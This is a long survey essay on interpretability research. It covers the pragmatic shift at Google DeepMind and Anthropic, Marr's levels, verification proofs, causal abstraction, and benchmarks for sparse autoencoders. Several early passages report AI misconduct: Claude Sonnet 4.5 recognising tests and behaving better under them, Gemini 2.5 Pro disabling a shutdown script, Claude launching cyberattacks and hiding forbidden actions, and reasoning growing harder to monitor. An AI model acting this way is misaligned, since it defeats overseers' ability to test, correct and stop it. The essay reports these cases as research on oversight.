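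Part of the reason was disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, including the team's own. It had spent much of 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error of SAEs at a given sparsity. In hindsight, the researchers couldn't say what a better score meant, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE could be relied on for anything in particular. Zero error would have been excellent but seemed unrealistic. Testing SAEs on tasks was more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on sparse latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

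The team's motivating example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with this awareness and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda (2025), who leads the Google DeepMind team, uses the same case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for objective tasks over complete understanding. The 8 per cent should be read with care, because subtracting a direction could itself cause bad behaviour. In its post, the team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

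In some cases, no interpretability tool was necessary. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being told that it would be shut down before it finished solving maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They concluded, without examining any activations, that the behaviour had a benign explanation.

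A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced its own change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research that describes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

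Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand than with disappointment. Claude and other systems have misbehaved, including by launching cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

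In the Gemini case, reading the written reasoning was enough, so any tool that examined activations would have taken more work than necessary. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, reading what they write will work less well, and the same tool may become the better choice. A finding that a method doesn't beat the baseline can therefore go out of date even if nobody improves the method.

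The two teams also differ on how to use tasks. According to the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research, and prefers to explore an odd behaviour freely until it makes sense. The Google DeepMind team recommends that most researchers set a time limit on such exploration (it aims for two weeks) and then look for a task the findings help with.

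Cammarata thinks the outlook for full understanding is far better than many researchers feared, because a network's own neurons may be usable as its building blocks. If so, superposition, which the Google DeepMind team lists among the obstacles, matters less than it seemed. But readable neurons wouldn't remove two other obstacles on that list: models' growing use of tools and long conversations, and their tendency to compensate when a researcher removes a component.

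### When a method works and nobody understands the model

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that judging interpretability by tasks gradually replaces understanding with performance as the measure of success. It argues that interpretability research has to do the extra work of opening up the model, yet competes with methods that don't. Researchers then keep whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it helped anyone understand anything.

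The Sonnet 4.5 case supports this. According to the Google DeepMind team, the researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model, but the steering still worked. An edit may also succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Tasks can also reward a narrow trick. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every model that lies without admitting it.

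A good reply is that a task can at least show a method to be wrong. SAE researchers could have gone on lowering reconstruction error for years without getting a result that counted against the method, but the prediction about unfamiliar data could fail, and it mostly did. The Google DeepMind team adds that a task can be about understanding. If someone claims that a single direction in a model controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and anyone can try it. A researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives its user can look for the smallest change to the prompt that should stop the deception.

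I find this hard to fault, but a failed task has several possible explanations. The SAE may have been badly trained, or the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, as the comparison on CLaS-Bench illustrates. Failure at steering also doesn't make a latent less readable. A latent that is active on exactly the French texts deserves the label "French text", even if it is useless for controlling what language the model writes.

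How well a task measures interpretability depends on whether a person must understand something to succeed at it. An engineer can subtract a direction without understanding it, so a good result is evidence about control. An investigator who must predict what a model will do next, using only an account of its activations, has to understand the account or guess well. This test comes much closer to measuring interpretability, though only for that investigator and that prediction.

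Judging interpretability by its usefulness may also undervalue curiosity-driven research. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have forecast the uses of their theories, let alone produced them under a ten-year deadline. The team accepts that this might be right. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but agree that some researchers should do it. They argue that too many already do, relative to its value. That is a judgement about what the next researcher should work on, which no experiment on a network will settle.

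### Explanations in EU law

The European Union's AI Act also sets requirements for particular purposes, and these concern outputs and decisions, not internal representations. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Discussing earlier EU rules in 2016, Lipton asked how anyone could prove such an explanation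 correct and "not merely appeasing", and suggested that it should contain claims that a person can test and contest. The bank can meet that standard without anyone knowing what $u$ means. If it tells an applicant that clearing the card debt would have lowered their score from 4 to 1, the applicant can ask it to check by running the model again without the debt.

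## Interpretable at what level of analysis

A reader with a given purpose could still get different kinds of description. One can describe the ball-sorter by its task, its arithmetic or its weights, and there is a similar choice for every network.

### Marr's levels on a clock face

The neuroscientist David Marr drew the standard distinction between levels of analysis in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing for it to compute. The level of representations and algorithms covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and what procedure leads from one to the other. The implementation level covers what physical parts carry out the procedure.

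Networks that add numbers modulo $p$ make good examples. To add modulo $p$ is to add and keep the remainder after division by $p$, as a clock does with $p = 12$, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it used trigonometry. On a clock face, the procedure begins by representing each number $a$ as the cosine and sine of $30a$ degrees, which give the position of an hour hand. It then combines the angles of the two numbers using the identity

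$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and the matching one for sines. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(30^\circ \times (a + b - c))$. For 9 + 5, the answer 2 scores 1, the answer 3 scores 0.87 and the answer 8 scores −1.

The right answer has the highest score, but only by a small margin, so the network adds up the scores from several dials that turn at different speeds. On a second dial that turns 150 degrees per hour, the answer 3 scores −0.87. When the scores from both dials are added, the right answer scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1.

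| Marr's level | Description of the clock network |
|---|---|
| Computational | It finds the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 12 |
| Representations and algorithms | It turns numbers into angles, adds the angles, and scores each answer by a cosine |
| Implementation | It multiplies these vectors by these weights and applies these non-linear functions, on this chip |

The middle row doesn't follow from the top one, since a table of 144 stored answers would give the same sums. Someone who only wants to know what the network outputs for 9 and 5 can ignore the difference. It matters for predicting whether the network will be right about pairs missing from its training data, because the trigonometry works for every pair, while memorised answers cover only the pairs the network was trained on.

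*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares the history of interpretability research with that of psychology. Behaviourists explained what people did by stimulus and response, without reference to mental states. Their approach lost ground in the 1960s, partly because it couldn't account for how people learn language or hold things in memory. Davies and Khakzar liken saliency maps and similar explanations of single outputs to behaviourism, and think interpretability research is ready for a similar shift towards representations and algorithms. They would keep explanations of behaviour, which they consider complementary.

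They divide work at Marr's middle level into two kinds. Semantic interpretation identifies the properties a network represents and uses ("this pair of numbers is the angle for $a$"), and algorithmic interpretation identifies what the network does with them ("it adds the angles"). They point out that the middle level is trivial without some interpretation, because one can always call the activation vectors the representations and the network's whole calculation the algorithm. That description fits every network, so it gives no information about any particular one.

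### Two algorithms for the same task

Even when researchers know the task and every weight, they can disagree about the middle level. The best-documented case is group multiplication, which includes modular addition. A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. Doing shuffle $y$ and then shuffle $x$ gives another shuffle, $x \star y$. The network receives $x$ and $y$ and must output $x \star y$. In 2023 two teams studied networks of the same design on this task and described different algorithms.

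Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the network uses matrices. Mathematicians can assign each shuffle $x$ a matrix $\rho(x)$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. On this account, the network computes $\rho(x)\rho(y)$ and gives each candidate answer $z$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(x \star y \star z^{-1}),$$

where $z^{-1}$ undoes $z$ and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $z = x \star y$, because undoing the right shuffle leaves every card where it started. On the clock face the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by an angle $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$, so the same account covers the trigonometric procedure.

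Stander and colleagues proposed that each neuron tracks a single card. For example, one neuron might detect whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 4. Shuffle $y$ moves that card to some position, and shuffle $x$ moves the card in some position to position 4. The card ends up in position 4 exactly when those two positions are the same. The neuron receives one number that depends on $y$ and another that depends on $x$, and these cancel when the positions match. When they don't match, the neuron can become active, which makes the model more likely to choose answers that send the card somewhere else. This is the coset account, named after the mathematical term for a set such as "all the shuffles that send the card in position 1 to position 4".

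In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each noticed a real property of the neurons. The matrices the network uses also rearrange a small set of points. In the most common case, there are five points, evenly spaced in four-dimensional space, and the network has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. A neuron's input weights fit this description if and only if they have both properties.

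The combined account also explained why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another family of the same size, which had been a puzzle. The smallest suitable set has five points for the common family and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of the network's accuracy, using a method from Gross and colleagues (2024). They wrote a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a percentage that the network's true accuracy can't be below, even if the explanation is false. Testing all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives a perfect guarantee without any explanation. A good explanation should give a guarantee nearly as high with less computation.

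The verifier has four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it finds a margin by which the right answer must beat every other answer in the idealised network.
3. It works out how much of that margin the real network's departures from the ideal could remove.
4. It counts the pairs for which some of the margin must survive.

On the clock face, the two-dial procedure gives the right answer a score of 2 and the others at most 1. If every score in a real network is within 0.4 of the ideal, the right answer scores at least 1.6 and the others at most 1.4, so the network must be right. If we know only that the scores are within 0.6, we can't conclude that the network is right, though it may still be right every time.

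The explanation saves work because, in the idealised network, a candidate answer's score depends only on its difference from the right answer ($a + b - c$ on the clock). Checking one pair of inputs to that network is therefore enough to check every pair.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card shuffles. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0 per cent for every network. Their own account gave an average guarantee of 50.4 per cent and took about a third as long as exhaustive testing (0.75 seconds against 2.20). Its guarantees were near 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and 0 for most of the rest. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks did depart from the account, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs.

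A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation is nearly complete, but a guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against one, because the verifier must assume the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out. Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from either earlier account alone, and both accounts have gaps. The coset account leaves several things open, such as the exact numbers that have to cancel, and Wu and colleagues accept that they may have translated it more harshly than necessary. The matrix account doesn't explain how a network that only adds and applies ReLUs multiplies matrices.

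The proofs did reveal something that interventions had missed. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by editing their network's activations. Wu and colleagues repeated these edits on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it.

The proofs measure how complete and economical an explanation is. Those are good criteria for ranking explanations for a machine, but they don't measure whether a person can follow one. The verifier reads a label for every neuron, and a person needs some advanced algebra to understand the labels. Most people would find "this neuron checks whether card 1 reaches position 4" much easier to understand, though that explanation gave a guarantee of zero.

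### Causal abstraction

Researchers have applied this kind of proof to small networks with exactly defined tasks. Causal abstraction is a more widely used standard. A high-level account of a network meets it if the results of interventions on the account match those of the corresponding interventions on the network.

Suppose a network sees two pairs of letters and answers "yes" if the letters are equal in both pairs or in neither. For AABC the answer is "no", because only the first pair is equal. A researcher proposes that the network works out whether the first pair is equal, stores the result, and compares it with the result for the second pair. To test this, they take another input, ABCC, whose first pair is unequal. When the proposed algorithm processes AABC, replacing the stored "equal" with the "unequal" from ABCC changes the answer to "yes".

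The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. They run it on ABCC, copy the part of the activation vector that supposedly holds the first result, and paste it into the run on AABC. If the network also changes its answer to "yes", the swap counts as a success. The share of successes over many swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The outcome depends on which part of the vector the researcher copies. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and colleagues, uses training to search for a rotation of the activation vector that puts the stored result in a few coordinates. This allows the map between the network and the algorithm to include a variable spread across many neurons.

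The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit the map to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of every network that solves the task, for swaps of this kind. The two most important assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activation vector at any layer, and that at every layer, each possible output has some vector that leads to it.

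The letter task shows roughly why. Each input has its own activation vector, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the vector, compute whether the first pair is equal, and write the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, this coordinate can contradict the input identified by the other coordinates, which never happens with an ordinary input. The inverse map can therefore turn the contradictory combination into whatever vector makes the network give the required answer. Every swap succeeds even if the network never compares the letters, because the map compares them.

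Sutter and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find such maps. They used the same task as Mahale, in which a language model must choose which of two names ends a sentence. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". They tried to match a simple algorithm for this task to Pythia models of several sizes. With a powerful non-linear map, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model they tested began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

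### What justifies a simpler map?

Keeping the map simple is one way to avoid this problem. With linear maps, the scores stayed low for untrained models and rose roughly as the model learned the task, so a high score carried some information. Sutter and colleagues agree that the restriction avoids the problem, but they ask what justifies imposing it.

If researchers use a linear map because they believe networks store information linearly, the test can't also serve as evidence for that belief. Linear storage also has exceptions, such as the single number that stored both "red" and "large" in superposition. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear view, but they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so it too may have learned part of the task.

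One alternative is to allow the map only as much complexity as the network's next layer could use. Davies and Khakzar report a similar argument, that a probe should resemble the model it examines. As an extreme example of what can go wrong, they describe a language model attached to a fixed image encoder and trained to write captions. The language model is technically a probe of the encoder, but it would be odd to credit the encoder with the grammar of the captions.

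Another option is to require the map to work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names. The maps worked on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with different names. This seems the more promising option, because it penalises a map that has memorised its training examples without assuming anything about how the network stores information. But the result depends on how much the new cases differ from the training examples, which the researcher decides.

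### More than one fit, even with simple maps

Ruling out elaborate maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler steps compute this function. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepts either.

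The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. They then described each neuron in a circuit as a logical step such as "and" or "or". On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent descriptions. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for sets of neurons that passed every interchange test. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network, and both algorithms had perfect matches.

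As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because less of the network was unused.

These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. In a network with redundant neurons, both explanations may be right, since either set of neurons may be enough to produce the output. It is more troubling that different algorithms passed the same test. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, but the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear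 in larger models should have to show why.

A linear map can also find something that the network doesn't use, as happened with the edit to the three-number network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, trace such edits to a mixture of two directions,

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}).$$

The value along the disconnected direction $v_{\text{disc}}$ differs between two inputs, but no later part of the model responds to it. The value along the dormant direction $v_{\text{dorm}}$ is the same on both inputs, but changing it could change the output. Copying the value along $v$ from one input to the other moves half the difference into the dormant direction, which changes the output.

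The MLP layers of transformers are especially prone to this because they have many disconnected directions. If a layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search on the task with the two names and found a misleading direction of this kind. It seemed to encode the names' positions, but it lay in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the running sum between layers, which further experiments supported.

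The same effect may explain why adjusting the weights of one layer can change what a model says about a fact, such as the location of a landmark, even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. According to Makelov and colleagues, such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of distributed alignment search replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That defence is reasonable if the aim was control, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to know which algorithm the model actually uses.

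### How finely to divide a representation

Researchers who agree on the level of description still have to choose how fine-grained it should be. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one of which responded mainly to the digits. Researchers call this feature splitting. Latents can also be broken down with a second sparse autoencoder. In 2025 Leask and colleagues trained one on the dictionary directions of a first and found that a latent for Einstein, for instance, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

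A related effect is absorption, in which a specialised latent activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. In a dictionary with a latent for "cherry", the latent for "red" may not activate on cherries, because the cherry latent already includes the colour. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent.

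For some representations there may be no right number of latents. One example is a dial whose hand can point in any direction, represented by two numbers. A dictionary with four directions, at right angles, can reconstruct every position exactly, but a hand halfway between two of them needs both. For a hand of length 1, the sparsity penalty at that position is about $1.41\lambda$. With twelve evenly spaced directions the highest penalty is about $1.04\lambda$, and with sixty it is about $1.001\lambda$. The loss always slightly favours a finer division, so it never indicates where to stop. A person would probably call the whole dial the unit. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer methods that look for planes and curved surfaces as well as single directions, which would suit this case better.

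Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, try to define the right unit before measuring anything. They propose that a dictionary should provide "atomic interpretable units", to which people can assign credit for an output without dividing them further. They derive five requirements:

- Each concept has only one unit.
- Every concept has a unit.
- Each unit stands for only one concept.
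- No unit goes unused.
- Only a few units are active on each input, since nobody can read an explanation with a thousand terms.

The first four amount to a one-to-one match between units and concepts. A dictionary with too few units must leave out or combine concepts, and one with too many must contain duplicate or unused units.

Zhang and Wang also found a flaw in the usual way of scoring dictionaries, which gives every latent equal weight. In a typical dictionary they tested, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input, and in some dictionaries for more than 30 per cent. The latents with the largest shares tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant. An average over thousands of rarely active latents can therefore make a dictionary look more readable than it is for the inputs someone wants explained.

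This correction is useful, but the framework doesn't determine how detailed the concepts should be. "Too many" and "too few" are relative to an ideal number of concepts, and Zhang and Wang state that the list of concepts has to come with a chosen level of detail. For an ordinary language model, nobody has the full list. "Einstein" may be a good unit for explaining why a model mentioned relativity, but the part that stands for Germany may matter more for explaining why it switched to German.

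### Is one level privileged?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the strongest case that one description has a special status. They argue that a network that generalises well contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over learned representations. An account is faithful if the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the real ones. By this standard, a table of 144 stored answers is an unfaithful account of the clock network, even though it gets every sum right.

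This favours Marr's middle, algorithmic level over the other two. A description of the task leaves out how the network performs it. At the implementation level, every network has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a straightforward explanation, a record of each arithmetic step from input to output. This record amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output, but it is too long and specific to help anyone understand why.

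They also argue that the explanation inside a network is unique. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, an account that correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer and under interventions could be badly wrong only by a remarkable coincidence.

That is a good reason to trust an account that has passed many different tests, but two accounts can both be roughly true. The matrix and coset accounts each captured a real property of the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Matching activations layer by layer is a stricter test than theirs and might eliminate some of the rival explanations they found. It would not distinguish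 between two accounts that match the activations equally well but divide them differently.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the best explanation depends on the concepts a reader starts with and on what the reader wants to do. Somebody who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can accept a rough account, while somebody who must guarantee its safety needs a precise one. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Their position is compatible with the view that "interpretable" describes a relation to a reader, because the reader's needs determine which of the accounts that are true of the network is useful.

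A correct account at a low level may also fail to answer questions at a higher one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this with physics, where it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. A complete list of what each neuron detects might similarly leave a safety researcher unable to tell whether the model is deceiving its user.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the higher-level account, given good explanations, enough time, and aids to memory. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism and offer no argument for it, but they think interpretability research can't succeed unless at least a weak version is true. The clock network is an encouraging case, since someone who knows no trigonometry can still understand that it adds by turning dials.

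## Planted features and random controls as stand-ins for ground truth

Researchers could check accounts of the clock network because they already knew how addition on a clock face works. Nobody has a comparable reference for a language model, so researchers use two substitutes. They build a case with a known right answer and see whether a method finds it, or they remove what the method is supposed to find and check that its score falls. Researchers tested saliency maps both ways, by pasting photographs together and by randomising a classifier's weights.

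### Known directions in artificial data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers each out of 3,200 known directions, which they had drawn at random. Each vector was a sum of about 20 of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th direction, $b_i$ is 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't, and $c_i$ is its strength. The superposition hypothesis describes this structure. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 3,200 latents, of which about 20 were active at a time, so the dictionary's size and sparsity matched the data. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was more than 0.8.

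They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. TopK fixes the number of active latents for each input, while BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, so the first few latents must reconstruct the input fairly well on their own.

In the more realistic version of the test, the most common directions appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained 67 per cent of the variance.

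These percentages weight every direction equally. The SAEs found almost only the most common ones, and with these frequencies the most common 9 per cent account for about 60 per cent of all appearances. The most common 43 per cent account for about 99 per cent, so TopK may have found nearly everything in a typical vector. But this doesn't help someone looking for a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a model is deceiving its user.

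### How wrong directions give good reconstructions

In the ball-sorting network, an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the true directions, which are (1, 0) for redness and (0, 1) for size. Suppose an SAE learns three diagonal directions of length 1, pointing towards (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and may use two at a time. It can rebuild the small red ball, (0.9, 0.2), as 0.78 of the first plus 0.49 of the second. It can also rebuild every other ball exactly, so it explains all of the variance. But no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either true direction, so the SAE has recovered neither by the 0.8 standard.

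Even random directions can reconstruct a vector well when there are thousands to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions, the closest to a given vector of 100 numbers typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, and so accounts for about 12 per cent of its squared length. If we subtract that part, find the direction closest to what is left, and continue until we have used 20 directions, about $0.88^{20}$, or 8 per cent, of the squared length remains. An ordinary SAE with random directions can't match this, because it chooses all its latents at once using simple weighted sums.

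*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 directions in vectors of 768 numbers, with about 34 active at a time. Some directions tend to appear together, and others can appear only when a parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time and, as one would expect, recovered the planted directions poorly, though they gave the best reconstructions. When the researchers packed the directions more tightly, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the directions less well. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the vectors poorly but recovered the directions best.

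No architecture fully recovered the directions. The researchers scored how well each latent detected its matching feature, counting both misses and false alarms, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not separate out.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four kinds of SAE on the same benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK best and Matryoshka worst. The two groups used different training settings and different formulas for measuring recovery. So even when the planted features are known, which method ranks best can depend on how researchers train and score it.

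### What planted directions assume

Someone who plants features also knows how many are active at a time, which nobody knows for a language model. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) planted 4,096 equally common directions, with three in each vector. TopK recovered nearly all of them, and so did the researchers' own method, Group Bias Adaptation, which adjusts each latent until it is active at about a chosen frequency. They also prove that a simplified form of their method recovers every direction if the data follow their statistical model.

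Lamsiyah and colleagues report a less encouraging experiment by the same group, with 128 planted directions and a stricter threshold of 0.9. Raising the number of active latents from 20 to 50 cut TopK's recovery from 98.4 per cent to 23.4 per cent. Group Bias Adaptation's recovery fell from 100 per cent to 3.9 per cent when its targets didn't cover the true range of frequencies. Someone who applied either method to a real model would not know which of these situations they were in.

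A more basic objection is that planted cases assume the very structure in question. If a real network stores some things on curved surfaces, or has no definite list of features, then we learn little about it from success with planted directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and present their benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails even when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model. They also argue that because the features were directions by construction, the failures must come from the SAEs and not from the superposition hypothesis, and that better SAEs may fix them.

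This is a good reason to keep working on SAEs, but the planted case may not be easier than the real one in every respect. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the features ended up in arrangements that limit interference, such as the corners of a pentagon, whereas Korznikov and colleagues placed theirs at random. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say that nobody knows how many features, or how much correlation, would make the artificial data realistic.

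Planted directions also have no meaning. Each is a list of random numbers, so an SAE that recovered one perfectly would give a reader nothing to understand. This limits how well planted data can test the scores researchers use on real models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the planted data, added a perfect one built from the true directions, and checked whether standard scores ranked them correctly.

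Sparse probing tracked true recovery fairly well. With four latents, the rank correlation was between 0.65 and 0.76 for concepts the SAEs had room to represent. It was worse at distinguishing between the better SAEs. On the easiest tasks, with 16 latents, nearly all of them were more than 99 per cent accurate, though their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Another score measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when a researcher deletes the latents tied to gender. The classifier is trained on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. On the planted version of this test, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Researchers could not have discovered this failure on a language model, where there is no perfect SAE to test.

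Planted directions can validate several scores, but not the automated interpretation score, which comes closest to measuring interpretability. Chanin could not check that score this way because it requires features that someone can describe in words.

### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can also plant a whole computation. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, the program might read a string of letters and report, at each position, what share of the letters so far were "x". Tracr gives each variable in the program its own coordinates in the running sum between layers, so anyone can look up where the network stores "this letter is an x" and the share. Researchers can then test whether a method that claims to find a network's variables finds these.

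Tracr's weights look very different from those of trained models. As a compromise, InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) trains ordinary transformers to match a known program under the interchange interventions used to test causal abstraction, while penalizing any effect on the output from parts outside the intended circuit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a resource for testing circuit-finding methods that is not directly applicable to SAEs.

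Both approaches guarantee that the planted program is a correct account of the network, but not that it is the only one. The exhaustive searches on tiny "exclusive or" networks found different algorithms that passed the same swaps, and a network built to follow one program might also fit another. A method that returned the second program would score lower, although its answer might also be correct.

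### Board games

Board games provide a known answer to look for in a network that was trained without planted features. The Othello model described earlier comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which uses the game because its rules are simple but it has too many possible move sequences to memorise. The model receives only lists of moves, yet there is a definite fact at every point about which discs are where.

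Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on this model and on a similar one for chess. For chess they listed 768 statements of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each kind of piece on each square. Their first score, coverage, finds the single latent that best detects each statement and averages the results. Their second, reconstruction, tries to fill in the whole board using only latents that are right at least 95 per cent of the time when they are active. They computed the same scores for SAEs trained on a model with random weights, and for probes trained on the true positions. A perfect score is 1:

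| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random-weight model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs did much better at rebuilding the board than at matching single statements. A latent that is active only when White has castled kingside shows how this can happen. When it is active, a reader knows exactly where the king and a rook are, but it is a poor detector of "white rook on f1" because a rook can reach that square in other ways. A chess player can read this latent perfectly well, and it scores low on coverage only because castling isn't on the list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects what researchers thought to include.

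The known answers describe the game, and the network may represent it differently. The latents usually tracked "my king" and "your king", relative to the player about to move, where a person might have expected "White's king" and "Black's king". Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by recording activations only before White's moves. If they had included activations before Black's moves, accurate latents would have looked like bad detectors of colour. Designing a fair test therefore required knowledge of the network as well as of chess.

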